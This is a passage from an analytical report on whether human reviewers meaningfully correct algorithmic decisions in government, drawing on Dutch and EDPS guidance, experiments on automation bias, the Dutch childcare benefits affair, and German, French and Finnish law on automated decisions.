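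Counting overrides is the simplest method, and the authority calls it a starting point for further investigation. The agency's old review shows why a count needs context. If 30% of flagged claims contain an error, at most about 150 of the 500 proposed cuts can be right. If caseworkers had changed 5% of the proposals, the log would have recorded 25 overrides, but at least 325 of the remaining 475 cuts would still have been wrong.

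Because the new screen records the caseworker's provisional view, the agency can measure how often caseworkers change their decision after reading the model's reason, which is more useful. If they often switch from "pay" to "cut" with no new document in the file, the model is deciding those cases.

The authority also recommends mystery shopping, in which the organisation plants misleading data or outputs to see whether assessors notice. The agency plants ten invented claims with errors, so the test cannot harm real claimants. Including the random and planted files, the caseworkers have 560 files to review, which takes about 187 hours.

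The authority warns that monitoring can make assessors less willing to question an algorithm, as the Polish case shows. Under the EDPS checklist, organisations should record and analyse every override. Both positions make sense, but if an agency examines only overrides, its staff learn that disagreeing with the algorithm brings scrutiny. It would help to check a sample of the decisions where staff agreed with the algorithm just as closely.

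The Dutch tax administration may have little of this in place. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Toelichting op het verzoek om een plan te maken* (2025), an explanation sent to the tax administration that August, covers more than 100 tools for selecting tax returns and other cases for extra attention. The tax administration said that people were involved in the process for more than three quarters of them. The authority replied that it must now find out whether that involvement was meaningful. Fewer than 10% of the tools had a data protection impact assessment, which is where an organisation should record what its human reviewers do.

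### What respondents missed

Government bodies, companies, trade associations, foundations and academics responded to the draft. The authority summarised their comments in *Consultatie Betekenisvolle Menselijke Tussenkomst* (2025) without naming the respondents. One of them, the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), published its submission, in which it asks that intervention be "active, informed, empowered, and accountable".

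Many comments concerned the law around the guidance, including what a "decision" is, when one "significantly affects" somebody, and what legal status the document would have. The authority said in its July announcement, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), that the guidance did not deal with the first two questions. It promised to work on other key concepts, including "significantly affected" and what organisations must tell people about an automated decision. It published part of this work on 21 April 2026 as draft guidelines on the right to explanation, as Bodewits, Flamant and Baltus report in *What Dutch AI Decision-Making Guidance Means For Cos* (2026). According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM*, the authority sees explanation as a way for people to check the data and use their rights, including the right to human intervention.

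The July announcement presents the guidance as practical help, but the letter to the tax administration two weeks later suggests that it carries more legal weight. In the letter, the authority cites the guidance in listing what a meaningful check requires: the employee can use all relevant data and individual circumstances, has the competence and training to decide, and can and will go against the algorithm when necessary. It adds that a decision may still count as solely automated if the employee is under time pressure or the system is unclear. Ignoring the guidance does not itself break any rule, but an organisation that does so should expect its regulator to ask about these requirements.

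Some respondents went further than the authority and argued that meaningful intervention is impossible if nobody can explain the data and the algorithm in an understandable way, as with machine learning systems that look for complex patterns. In its draft, the authority had called this complexity a possible problem and pointed to techniques that may provide enough insight. The objection seems too strong for the benefits agency, where the reviewer can decide from the payslips whatever the model did, but it is much stronger where the reviewer has no independent evidence. The EDPS makes a similar point about credit scoring and job performance, where operators often lack a natural baseline for their own judgment. It also notes that many scholars recommend using models that people can understand from the outset for high-stakes decisions.

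Respondents also feared that assessors would be blamed for errors, although these often result from other people's choices. A reviewer's presence can make a system look legitimate while making it harder to hold anyone to account. The draft already contained a warning against this, but respondents wanted a clearer division of roles, a named senior person in charge of the process in larger organisations, and training for managers as well as assessors.

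Respondents raised two further gaps. One is "selective automation bias", in which an assessor follows the algorithm for one group of people and trusts her own judgment for another. The agency would miss this if it looked only at its total number of overrides, so it would have to compare overrides by group. Respondents also asked whether an organisation that buys its software can demand changes at all. An agency that bought its model can lengthen the review and retrain its staff, but it can add the two-stage screen only if the supplier is willing to build it.

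### Where the regulators differ

All three regulators say a person's presence is not enough and want that person to have authority, competence and access to the relevant data. The Dutch authority and the EDPS also want enough time, a neutral interface, training about automation bias, protection for staff who disagree and regular tests, all of which WP251 leaves out.

WP251, the Dutch authority and the EDPS do not require reviewers to form a view before they see the score. WP251 does not address the order of these steps. The Dutch authority suggests a test in which an assessor decides several cases before the algorithm gives any input, and the organisation compares the results. The EDPS comes closer to making this a regular practice, suggesting that operators may record their own decision first in tasks that are not urgent. It also wants auditors to assess whether the output should appear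 only on request or after the operator has decided. Its example is radiology, where some clinicians are encouraged to judge the image before they see the system's recommendation.

The agency's two-stage screen therefore goes further than any regulator requires. One drawback is that the caseworker spends time searching for a mismatch that the computer has already found. That seems worthwhile when she has twenty minutes and no emergency, because it shows what she would have thought on her own. An operator with thirty seconds to stop a wrong output would not have time for it.

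The EDPS is stricter about second reviewers. Its checklist calls for more than one person to independently oversee decisions with legal effects. Its 2025 paper describes two ways to do this: the second person reviews the first one's decision, or both judge at the same time without knowing the other's view, so that neither influences the other. The Dutch authority recommends teams mainly to combine expertise and share the mental load. If the agency's caseworkers propose 150 cuts and a colleague spends ten minutes on each, the second reviews take 25 hours. Limiting them to cuts makes sense because wrong cuts hurt claimants most.

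The two also disagree about explanations, at least in emphasis. The Dutch authority wants the screen to show which factors produced a score, and respondents supported that. The EDPS agrees that explanations help but warns that a simple and plausible one can lead reviewers to accept a wrong output. This is one reason to show the caseworker the model's explanation only after she has read the file.

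Following work by Sterz and colleagues (2024), the EDPS adds a condition not found in WP251: the reviewer must have "fitting intentions", meaning a real commitment to reducing risks for the people concerned. Its example is Robodebt, the Australian scheme that from 2016 to 2019 matched welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and sent out debt notices. According to the EDPS, staff had the power and the understanding to override the system, but performance targets rewarded the number of notices, and many employees processed them without proper review. The Dutch authority sees the same danger in an insurance intermediary that tells its assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. It focuses on which interests the organisation allows to influence decisions, which is probably easier to inspect than an employee's intentions.

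The sources differ most deeply on what "meaningful" means. In its letter to the tax administration, the Dutch authority calls human intervention meaningful if a person's assessment, rather than the computer's, determines the consequences. The EDPS, which says that its paper offers no legal interpretation, defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of the system's decisions. Suppose a caseworker distrusts self-employed claimants and cuts their payments even when the model and the documents suggest that nothing is wrong. Her involvement determines the outcome, so it could pass the Dutch test, though the agency may be discriminating unlawfully. It fails the EDPS's definition because it doesn't improve the decisions. The agency can show from its procedures and logs that caseworkers decide. To show that they decide better than the model would, it needs files for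 which it knows the right answer, such as the ten planted claims and the cuts that claimants later overturned.

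## Do human reviewers correct algorithmic errors in practice?

Human reviewers sometimes correct algorithmic errors. They seem to do best when they have information the algorithm lacks and the time to use it. When they see little beyond the score and the facts behind it, they tend to follow the score or depart from it for reasons of their own, and neither corrects many errors. Most of the evidence comes from experiments, because agencies seldom know which of their reviewers' decisions were right. Agencies can more easily count how often reviewers change an output, but this override rate is a poor measure of the quality of the review.

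### Automation bias and selective adherence

Automation bias can lead a caseworker to cut a benefit payment even when the agency's model flagged the claim only because an employer had reported one month twice. She may get there in small steps that each seem reasonable. She sees the flag first, so she expects to find something wrong. When she opens the tax record, she takes the high figure as confirmation, although the model used the same figure. Phoning the claimant would take twenty minutes, while agreeing with the flag takes one click. If the payslips show a lower income, she may assume that some are missing.

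Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, in which a person does nothing because the system raised no alert. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) reviews research that uses both terms. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga et al., 2020) summarises studies in which complex tasks and time pressure seem to increase over-reliance, while having to answer to others reduces it. Those studies also describe the opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, in which people prefer human judgement even when they can see that the algorithm is more accurate.

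Selective adherence means following advice when it fits one's prejudices. For example, a caseworker may half expect claimants with foreign names to fill in their forms wrongly. When the model flags such a claimant, she isn't surprised and doesn't check further. When it flags someone who reminds her of her neighbours, she looks for an innocent explanation, finds a duplicated month in the records and overrides the flag.

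A caseworker's review can introduce bias that the model did not have, and the agency could easily miss it. Suppose the model wrongly flags 100 people for cuts, 50 from each of two groups. The caseworker corrects 30 of the errors in the group she trusts and 10 in the other. She has caught 40% of the errors, which may look respectable, but the group she distrusts suffers 40 of the 60 wrong cuts that remain.

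### What happens when researchers plant bad advice

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested both tendencies in Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance, attributed to either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence about the teacher. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert, so the researchers found no automation bias. The researchers then varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more inclined to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority, whether the prediction came from the algorithm or the expert.

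The researchers repeated the design with civil servants shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, and this time found no selective adherence either. They thought the scandal might have made officials more alert to discrimination. However, the comparison with an expert shows only whether people trust an algorithm more than a person, and they could easily trust both too much.

Whether an experiment finds automation bias depends heavily on who takes part. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reviews research on AI systems that explain their outputs. Nine studies in the review found automation bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people on Amazon's crowdwork platform, who earn more by working fast and had no stake in tasks such as judging whether a stranger would reoffend. All four that found no bias used experts on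 tasks that fitted their work, and the studies that found bias among experts doing their real tasks found a much weaker effect. The review suggests that a lack of incentive to check the advice may explain much of the automation bias in earlier studies.

That is better news for hospitals than for benefits offices. A caseworker who has thirty seconds per file and whose manager counts finished cases has roughly the same incentives as a crowdworker, regardless of training.

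In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), people reviewing labels suggested by an AI system also corrected it less often when a correction took more work. Their attitudes towards AI predicted their success better than demographic factors did. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes what appears to be the same experiment, with 2,784 participants, and adds that people with a more favourable view of AI were less likely to correct its mistakes. The effect of effort supports the benefits agency's rule that caseworkers must give a reason whether they keep or cut the payment.

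### The European Commission's experiment on discrimination

The Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a larger experiment with professionals to test whether human overseers stop an AI system from discriminating (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

The researchers first recruited 528 people in Italy and Germany to act as applicants for jobs and loans. To measure job applicants' ability, they had each person add up as many sets of four numbers as possible in five minutes. For loans, each person received a sum that tripled in value and chose how much to pay back. The researchers then trained models to predict these results. The "fair" models used age, education, income and an interview score, and the "generic" ones also used gender and nationality. The generic models were about 91% to 92%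 accurate, compared with 84.5% for the fair models, but they favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat.

In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. One group had no AI, another had the fair model, and a third had the generic model. The researchers paid them according to how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. They also told participants what each model did, and warned those with the generic model that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

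The warning made little difference, since participants followed the discriminatory model about as much as the fair one. They didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI rated one applicant two grades above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following the AI every time.

The discriminatory "generic" model still changed whom participants chose. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. With the fair model, they no longer favoured women but still favoured Germans. With the generic model, they discriminated against women and against Italians. Reviewers can ignore a model's advice nearly half the time and still pass on its bias, because the model favours the same groups in every pair, while much of the reviewers' disagreement with it probably goes in different directions and cancels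 out.

Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the overseers showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that they overrode the fair model partly to suit their own preferences. The results only partly support the idea of selective adherence. Participants' stated preferences influenced their choices, but by the same amount with a fair model, a generic model or no model, so the AI did not amplify prejudice, at least in this experiment.

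The professionals also had a financial reason to accept the discrimination, because they earned money for good predictions and the generic model was more accurate. In follow-up interviews with 13 of them, they saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override, and feedback on how their past decisions had turned out. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, recommends both.

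The artificial setting probably made correction harder than it is in a good office. Participants saw six characteristics per applicant, all of which the generic model had also used, and could not phone a referee. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington hiring experiment in which correction was harder still. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and four of the five had equal credentials. Names and memberships signalled the candidates' race. Participants chose first without help and then with simulated AI recommendations that were neutral, moderately biased or severely biased. No single choice between equal candidates was a mistake, and nothing in their files could show that a recommendation was wrong. The bias showed only in the pattern across many choices, which an individual recruiter rarely sees.

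*Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* (Norton, 2026) reports a rate far above the 55% in the Joint Research Centre experiment. How closely people follow advice depends on how biased it is and on what else they know, so neither figure applies to recruiters in general.

### Caseworkers with something else to go on

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses a model to help staff decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. The model predicts how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault gave staff wrong scores in some cases, and De-Arteaga and colleagues used the fault to check whether staff noticed. Staff were less likely to follow the score when it was wrong. Even Green, who doubts that human oversight works, cites the study as showing that staff overrode many of the errors.

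The staff had the caller's account and the family's records, so they could form a view independently of the model, and they did this work every day. The finding is more useful than most laboratory results to an agency that wants to know what human reviewers can achieve, although one county's child protection staff may be unusually experienced.

Human review had much less success in Poland's employment service. From 2014, the service's software used 24 data points to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. Early statistics suggest that clerks changed the result in just under 1 in 100 cases, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*. Clerks made few changes because of their workload and fear of supervisors rather than enthusiasm for the system, as 44% of local job centres called profiling useless in their daily work.

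Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022), in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, studied the same clerks through interviews, documents and statistics. They found that clerks were critical of the algorithm but reluctant to correct it openly, and that some worked around it without recording a correction. For example, *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), from the Berlin research institute HIIG, reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to what the unemployed person expected. The software made this easy, because clerks had to fit a spoken answer about the main obstacle to finding work into one of 22 options. A clerk could change the profile by choosing another option, and she would be logged as having agreed with the computer.

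The 1% could therefore overstate or understate human influence, because many clerks let the computer decide and others influenced the outcome before there was anything to override. The system ended after a court ruling, not because of the clerks. The Constitutional Court ruled in 2018 that parliament, rather than the government, should have laid down what data the system used, and the government then moved to abolish it by December 2019.

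In Spain, the VioGén system scores the risk that a man who has attacked his partner will do so again. The Eticas Foundation, which audited the system externally in 2022, reported that police officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases. Officers can raise the score but not lower it, so they can correct only scores that are too low. In 2021, the newspaper *La Vanguardia* reported that staff in Catalan prisons departed from RisCanvi, which scores inmates' risk of reoffending, in about 3% of cases. Neither figure shows how many of the accepted scores were right.

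### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch tax administration pays parents an allowance towards the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials manually checked those with the highest scores. One of the model's indicators was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) found that the officials received no information about why the model had given an application a high score.

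An official who can see that the system flagged a case, but not why, can't notice that nationality keeps turning up among the reasons. She can only search the file until she finds a fault or gives up.

The officials often found a fault because the rules were strict. The tax administration could reclaim a whole year's allowance over a small mistake, such as a missing signature or a contribution that the parents did not fully pay. Tens of thousands of families got into trouble, many with debts they could not pay. A parliamentary inquiry called it an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the cabinet resigned the following month. The data protection authority later fined the tax administration €2.75 million for its unlawful and discriminatory use of nationality data.

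The model was only part of the cause. Investigators also pursued whole groups of parents who used the same childcare agency, and the harsh repayments resulted from how officials and courts interpreted the law. A careful reviewer who found a missing signature would have been correct to confirm the flag under those rules, and the family would still have been ruined. A reviewer can correct an algorithm's mistakes about the rules or the facts, but can do little about an unjust rule or a selection process that sends her too many files from one group.

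### Why the override rate cannot show whether review works

Suppose caseworkers at a benefits agency review 500 flagged claims and override 5, or 1%. If 400 of the flags were wrong, at least 395 errors remain. If only 5 were wrong and the caseworkers overrode exactly those, the review was perfect. The log would show the same 1% override rate in both cases, and also if the caseworkers had overridden five correct flags.

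| What lies behind the 1% | Wrong flags | Overrides of wrong flags | Overrides of right flags | Wrong flags that stand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no correction | 400 | 5 of 400 (1.25%) | 0 of 100 | 395 |
| Perfect review | 5 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 0 of 495 | 0 |
| Harmful review | 400 | 0 of 400 | 5 of 100 (5%) | 400 |

The agency needs the chance that a caseworker overrides a flag when it is wrong, *a*, and the chance that she overrides it when it is right, *b*. If a share *w* of the flags is wrong, then

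override rate = *w* × *a* + (1 − *w*) × *b*

The agency knows the override rate but none of the three numbers on the right, and many combinations of them would produce the same rate. Neither a high nor a low rate therefore shows whether review works. Review is more useful the further *a* exceeds *b*. A caseworker who overrode 30% of the flags at random would have an *a* and a *b* of 30%, and her review would be worthless.

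Even a reviewer who corrects most wrong flags can increase errors if the model is accurate enough. If a caseworker overrides 60% of wrong flags and 10% of right ones, and 150 of 500 flags are wrong, she corrects 90 and wrongly overrides 35 of the 350 right ones, so errors fall from 150 to 95. With a better model that produces only 25 wrong flags among 500, she corrects 15 and wrongly overrides about 48 right ones, so errors rise from 25 to about 58.

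That does not settle whether to keep her, because the two errors harm different people. Leaving a wrong flag in place cuts the payment of someone who did nothing wrong, while overriding a correct one overpays somebody. In the example with the better model, her review is still worthwhile if the agency considers a wrong cut more than about three times as bad as an overpayment. Agencies rarely have to state such a ratio, but until someone chooses one, nobody can tell whether the review helps.

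### Planting files with known answers

The agency can measure *a* and *b* only on flags it knows to be correct or incorrect. Appeals will not give it a fair sample, since many people never object and hardly anyone objects to an overpayment. It could have a second team investigate a random sample from scratch, which is reliable but slow, or it could plant test cases, often called seeded cases. Planting cases is a more systematic version of the mystery shopping that the Dutch data protection authority recommends.

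Staff outside the review team write fictitious claims and put them into the normal queue, each with a flag. In half of them, the documents show that the flag is wrong, for instance because an employer reported a month twice. In the other half, the claim contains the flagged error. The test needs both kinds because a caseworker who overrode every flag would get a perfect score if all the flags were wrong. The agency then counts how many flags of each kind the caseworkers overrode, and removes the fictitious claims before any payment goes out.

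Ten planted files are too few for a useful estimate. If caseworkers catch 6 of 10 wrong flags, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 26% to 88%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to about 50% to 70%. Reviewing 100 files of each kind, at twenty minutes each, takes about 67 hours. An agency that reviews a batch every month could spread this over a year by adding about 17 files to each batch, which would also make the test harder to spot.

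Planted files can also test for selective adherence. The agency can write pairs of claims that differ only in the claimant's name, give them to different caseworkers, and compare how often they override the algorithm on each version. In real files, a difference in override rates could always be due to something else in the claimants' circumstances.

Planted test cases contain only the errors their writers thought of, and the errors nobody at the agency has imagined may matter most. If wrong flags are common in the test but rare in the real queue, caseworkers may be more alert than usual. Staff may also be careful only because they expect a trap, or they may resent the test. Given the effect that fear of supervisors had in Poland, the agency should use the results to change the screen or the workload before it uses them to judge individuals.

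### Green's case against relying on reviewers

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and manuals on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen stress that staff keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human input. He argues that all three approaches assume people can oversee algorithms effectively, and that policymakers have not checked this.

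Green notes that a ban on solely automated decisions is easy to avoid by adding a token reviewer, and that it does not address systems in which a human already makes the final decision. Human discretion often makes decisions worse. In several US jurisdictions, judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, and they often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green writes that measures meant to make oversight "meaningful" also have limits, because authority to override does not help people who override badly, explanations can increase trust in wrong advice, and training reduces automation bias without removing it.

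Green's second objection would hold even if reviewers were better at correcting errors. He thinks a human reviewer makes a poor system look safe, so agencies adopt tools they would otherwise have to defend. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing, as long as the score did not determine the sentence. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular, because a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that is the influence the court was worried about.

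Human reviewers can take the blame for a system's errors. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system and the police chief blamed the investigators, and the chief said that facial recognition had not failed. The police force disciplined the detective and the commanding officer, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time and the detective had not chosen to buy it.

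Green proposes "institutional oversight" as an alternative, in which an agency must justify an algorithm before using it. The agency would have to explain in a written report why the algorithm suits the decision, and some uses would be prohibited however accurate the tool. If the agency relies on human oversight, it must show that people can oversee the algorithm, first in experiments with laypeople, then with the staff who will use it, and through monitoring after launch. Oversight would be presumed ineffective until the agency showed otherwise. The public or an elected body would have to approve the report. Green models the proposal on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

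### Can better design rescue the reviewer?

Some evidence also supports the view that better design can improve oversight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that automation bias varies with the task, the interface and accountability, all of which an organisation can change. The review of explainable AI studies suggests that incentives matter too, and the Allegheny staff caught many wrong scores during ordinary work. In a case study of lending, HIIG considers human judgement indispensable in ambiguous credit cases. The EDPS and the Dutch data protection authority base their detailed advice on similar hopes, but neither shows what share of errors a reviewer who follows it would catch.

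Green partly agrees. He calls the potential of better design an open empirical question and cites research in which people worked better with an algorithm after making their own preliminary decision, as the benefits agency's two-stage screen requires. But he expects the gains to be limited. Governments adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff, then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them.

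That argument is strong for predictions and much weaker for facts. Nobody can look up whether a defendant will reoffend, so a judge who departs from the score is choosing one guess over another. But a caseworker can check a payslip to see whether an employer reported March's pay twice, and can establish this better than a model that never sees payslips. Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions about people, such as those in bail decisions. Decisions on public benefits, tax and many licences involve more checking of facts, so reviewers who disagree with the algorithm are more likely to be right. Credit scoring and recruitment seem to depend more on prediction, as bail does.

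Better design does not answer Green's worry about legitimacy, because an effective reviewer makes an unjust system easier to defend. But his rule that oversight should be tested before anyone relies on it would also suit defenders of oversight, since testing is the only way to show that their designs work. If a test failed, the designers would improve the screen and try again, while Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision or, if the algorithm is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion, leave the decision mostly or entirely to it. An agency in the EU that left the decision to the algorithm would need a statute authorising the automation under Article 22 of the GDPR. Keeping a reviewer who adds nothing is often easier, but it is legally riskier than it looks.

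## What human role do national laws in the EU prescribe?

Article 22 of the GDPR largely leaves national parliaments to choose the safeguards for decisions they allow authorities to automate, and Germany, France, Finland, Sweden and Italy have chosen very differently. German law allows full automation where an official would have no discretion. French law excludes algorithms that rewrite their own rules, and Finnish law requires people to write the rules in advance and answer for them. Swedish law simply permits automated decisions, while Italian law leaves every decision in which an authority uses AI to a person. None of the five has many rules for cases where a score guides an official who formally makes the decision, as with the benefits agency's 500 selected claims.

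### Germany: automation where the law leaves no choice

Under section 35a of the German Administrative Procedure Act, as reproduced in Lexmea's *Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, an authority may issue an administrative act (a formal decision in an individual case) entirely by automatic devices ("vollständig durch automatische Einrichtungen") if a legal provision permits it. The case must also involve neither discretion nor a margin of assessment ("weder ein Ermessen noch ein Beurteilungsspielraum").

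Officials have discretion when the law lets them choose what to do, for example when an agency "may" waive a repayment. They have a margin of assessment when the law gives them the final decision on whether a vague condition applies, as when an examiner judges a candidate's performance. If a statute fixes a benefit by income and household size, the amount involves neither, so a computer could set it, but an official would need to decide on a waiver for hardship.

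A statute or regulation has to authorise automation for each type of decision, because Section 35a does not do so itself. A rule-maker therefore has to consider each type before an authority automates it.

Tax and social law have a looser test. Guckelberger's lecture *Algorithmenbasierte Verwaltungsentscheidungen* (2024) describes a 2016 act on tax procedure as the turning point at which German law recognised fully automated decisions. Under the tax and social codes, an authority may automate a decision unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case, and it decides for itself whether to automate. The wording differs between the tax code ("exclusively automated") and section 35a ("wholly" automatic), but *Germany* (2026), a survey of German administrative law, treats the two terms as synonyms.

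The benefits agency would probably come under the social code. It could pay the 9,500 claims with low scores automatically, because nothing about them requires an official to handle them. German law also requires an authority that issues decisions automatically to take account of relevant facts that the person supplies and that the automatic procedure would not find. If a claimant writes "my employer reported March twice" in a comment box, the agency cannot ignore it, so in practice somebody has to read it.

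Discretion is a questionable place to draw the line, though. The duplicated month involves no discretion, since either the employer reported March twice or it did not. Section 35a would let a computer issue a wrong cut for that reason if a legal provision allowed it. Where the law gives an official discretion, section 35a keeps the computer from deciding but does not restrict what the official may consult. A learned score could guide every hardship decision in the country, and section 35a would not apply as long as officials took the decisions.

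Section 88(5) of the German tax code allows tax offices to use risk management systems, which sort tax returns into those that need checking and those that do not. The system must select enough returns at random for a full check by officials. Officials must also examine the cases it flags and be able to pick other cases themselves. The tax administration must regularly review whether the system achieves its aims. It may keep details of the system secret where publication could endanger equal and lawful taxation, so taxpayers cannot easily find out why the system picked them.

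### Germany's two attempts at a scoring law

German lawmakers had to replace their existing permission for credit scoring, section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act, after the SCHUFA ruling left it in doubt.

The German cabinet adopted the *Entwurf eines Ersten Gesetzes zur Änderung des Bundesdatenschutzgesetzes* (Bundesregierung, 2024) in February 2024, and the Bundestag printed it in March. The bill's new section 37a would have allowed scores about a person's creditworthiness and future conduct in a contract, as an exception to Article 22. In return, it would have barred companies from scoring minors and from basing scores on sensitive data, names, data from social networks, payments into and out of bank accounts, or addresses.

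The Bundestag's internal affairs committee consulted ten experts. According to the news service idw, they agreed that a new rule was needed but disagreed about scoring. The bill lapsed after the governing coalition collapsed and voters elected a new Bundestag in February 2025.

The next government tried to add the section to its consumer credit bill, using a text that a ministry drafted for parliament to insert. Bitkom (2026), the German digital industry association, welcomed the aim of legal certainty but thought the draft would not achieve it. It objected most to the ban on address and account data, which has no exceptions. In its view, the ban would endanger established fraud prevention methods and work against consumers' interests.

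An address in a score can help to show that an applicant exists and lives where she claims to, or it can stand in for her neighbours' payment habits. The second use is much harder to defend, because she is not responsible for her neighbours' debts. A narrower ban could prohibit only that use, but a regulator would then have to find out how each model used the address. To enforce a complete ban, the regulator would need only a list of each model's inputs.

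The law firm Heuking (2026) expected a change to the data protection act during 2026, and the Bundestag's legal committee reported on the credit bill on 15 April (Deutscher Bundestag, *Beschlussempfehlung und Bericht des Ausschusses für Recht und Verbraucherschutz*, 2026). Neither source establishes whether section 37a became law, or in what form. SCHUFA has voluntarily reformed its score. According to PwC Legal, it also introduced a free online account where people can see their data and score at any time, which is more than the free annual copy the law guarantees.

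Section 37a mainly regulates what goes into a score. The human role in lending comes more from EU Directive 2023/2225, which the credit bill implements. If a lender's assessment of creditworthiness "involves" automated processing, the consumer can request human intervention, which includes an explanation, a chance to respond and a review of the decision. This right applies even if an employee takes part in the assessment, because the processing does not have to be solely automated. Member states had to transpose the directive by 20 November 2025 and apply it from 20 November 2026.

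### France: an algorithm the authority controls

The French act of 1978 barred decisions based solely on a computer profile. In 2018, shortly before the GDPR began to apply, the government proposed letting public authorities make individual decisions by algorithm alone. Members of both chambers tried to tighten the conditions for doing so.

The Senate's law committee adopted a new version of the article in March. *Amendement n° COM-60* (Joissains, 2018) kept a general prohibition with listed exceptions and ruled out any court decision based on profiling. In the National Assembly, deputies focused on machine-learning models. The bill already required authorities to keep control of an algorithm and its changes, and an amendment defined that control as the ability to explain to the person, "in detail and in an intelligible form", how the algorithm had treated their case. According to its explanatory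 note, the purpose was to prevent authorities from making automated decisions with algorithms that they no longer control and cannot explain, such as those based on deep learning.

The government responded with the Assemblée nationale's *Amendement n° 10* (2018), which the deputies adopted. It makes a solely automated decision void if the decision does not mention the algorithm. The explanation duty and this sanction both became law and, after a later renumbering, are now in Article 47 of the act. Other Assemblée nationale papers list safeguards that include a right of appeal and a ban on using sensitive data, such as data on health, ethnicity or political opinions.

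Senators, Bruno Retailleau first among them, took the law to the Constitutional Council before it came into force. They argued that a self-learning algorithm could redefine its own rules, so that the government would be handing its rule-making power to a machine. In the Conseil constitutionnel's *Décision n° 2018-765 DC du 12 juin 2018*, the Council upheld the provision because it allowed only decisions under rules and criteria that the authority had defined in advance. It then spelled out what followed from the safeguards:

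- **Secrecy.** If an authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without breaching a protected secret, the algorithm cannot be the sole basis of a decision.
- **Appeals.** An authority that reconsiders a decision on appeal cannot rely on the algorithm alone.
- **Self-learning.** An algorithm that can revise its own rules "without the control and validation" of the authority cannot be the sole basis of a decision.

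The last point applies only to models that revise their own rules without control, not to all machine learning. If the benefits agency's model updated itself every night with the latest results, it could not decide claims alone in France. If the agency instead trained the model once a year, and a statistician compared the new version with the old one and approved it, the model would no longer revise its rules without control. It would still have to pass the explanation test. An agency can show a claimant how twelve published weights produced a score, but probably not how a deep network produced the same score.

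It is also unclear whether a frozen model contains "rules and criteria defined in advance" by the authority. The agency chose and approved the model, but its weights were learned from past claims, and no official decided that a change of address should add four points. A strict reading would exclude learned models altogether. The Council's express reference to validation would then have little point, which supports the looser reading.

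In France, the secrecy condition prevents agencies from letting a secret fraud detection system decide alone. Agencies often want to keep these systems secret because claimants could adapt to them. The ban on sensitive data would also stop agencies from fully automating decisions on disability allowances, since a claim for one necessarily reveals something about the claimant's health.

French law is less strict when a person takes part in the decision. The government noted in its amendment that the duty to mention an algorithm covers every decision based on one, even when the algorithm was only one factor. A claimant whose caseworker looked at a score is therefore entitled to be told. But the sanction of nullity appears in the rule on solely automated decisions, so a decision is not automatically void if the caseworker's letter omits the notice.

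Some French universities used their own algorithms to help sort applications, and the law restricted access to these algorithms. The Conseil constitutionnel's *Commentaire Décision n° 2020-834 QPC du 3 avril 2020* (2020) explains the students' union UNEF's challenge to this restriction. The Council upheld it on condition that, after the admissions round, each university publish its criteria and the extent to which it had used algorithms. A rejected applicant therefore learns what role the algorithm played in general, but not how it affected her own application.

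A report on the French government's information site Vie publique describes court rulings and research that continue to question how much people contribute to decisions that authorities call "partially automated". *L'ineffectivité du droit d'accès à l'information sur les algorithmes* (2025), a study of the French right to information about algorithms, mentions the risk score that family benefit funds give to their recipients. Associations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, the highest administrative court, and the case was still pending in 2025. The funds use the score to choose whom to check, much as the benefits agency does, and Article 47 was not written for this use.

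### Finland: people write the rules and answer for them

Finland's general law on automated decisions grew out of a failed plan for the Finnish Immigration Service. In 2019, after an earlier version had lapsed with the parliamentary election, the government proposed letting the service decide cases by computer alone wherever it was allowed to decide without hearing the applicant. The service would have to publish the algorithm, and its director general would be responsible for the automated decisions.

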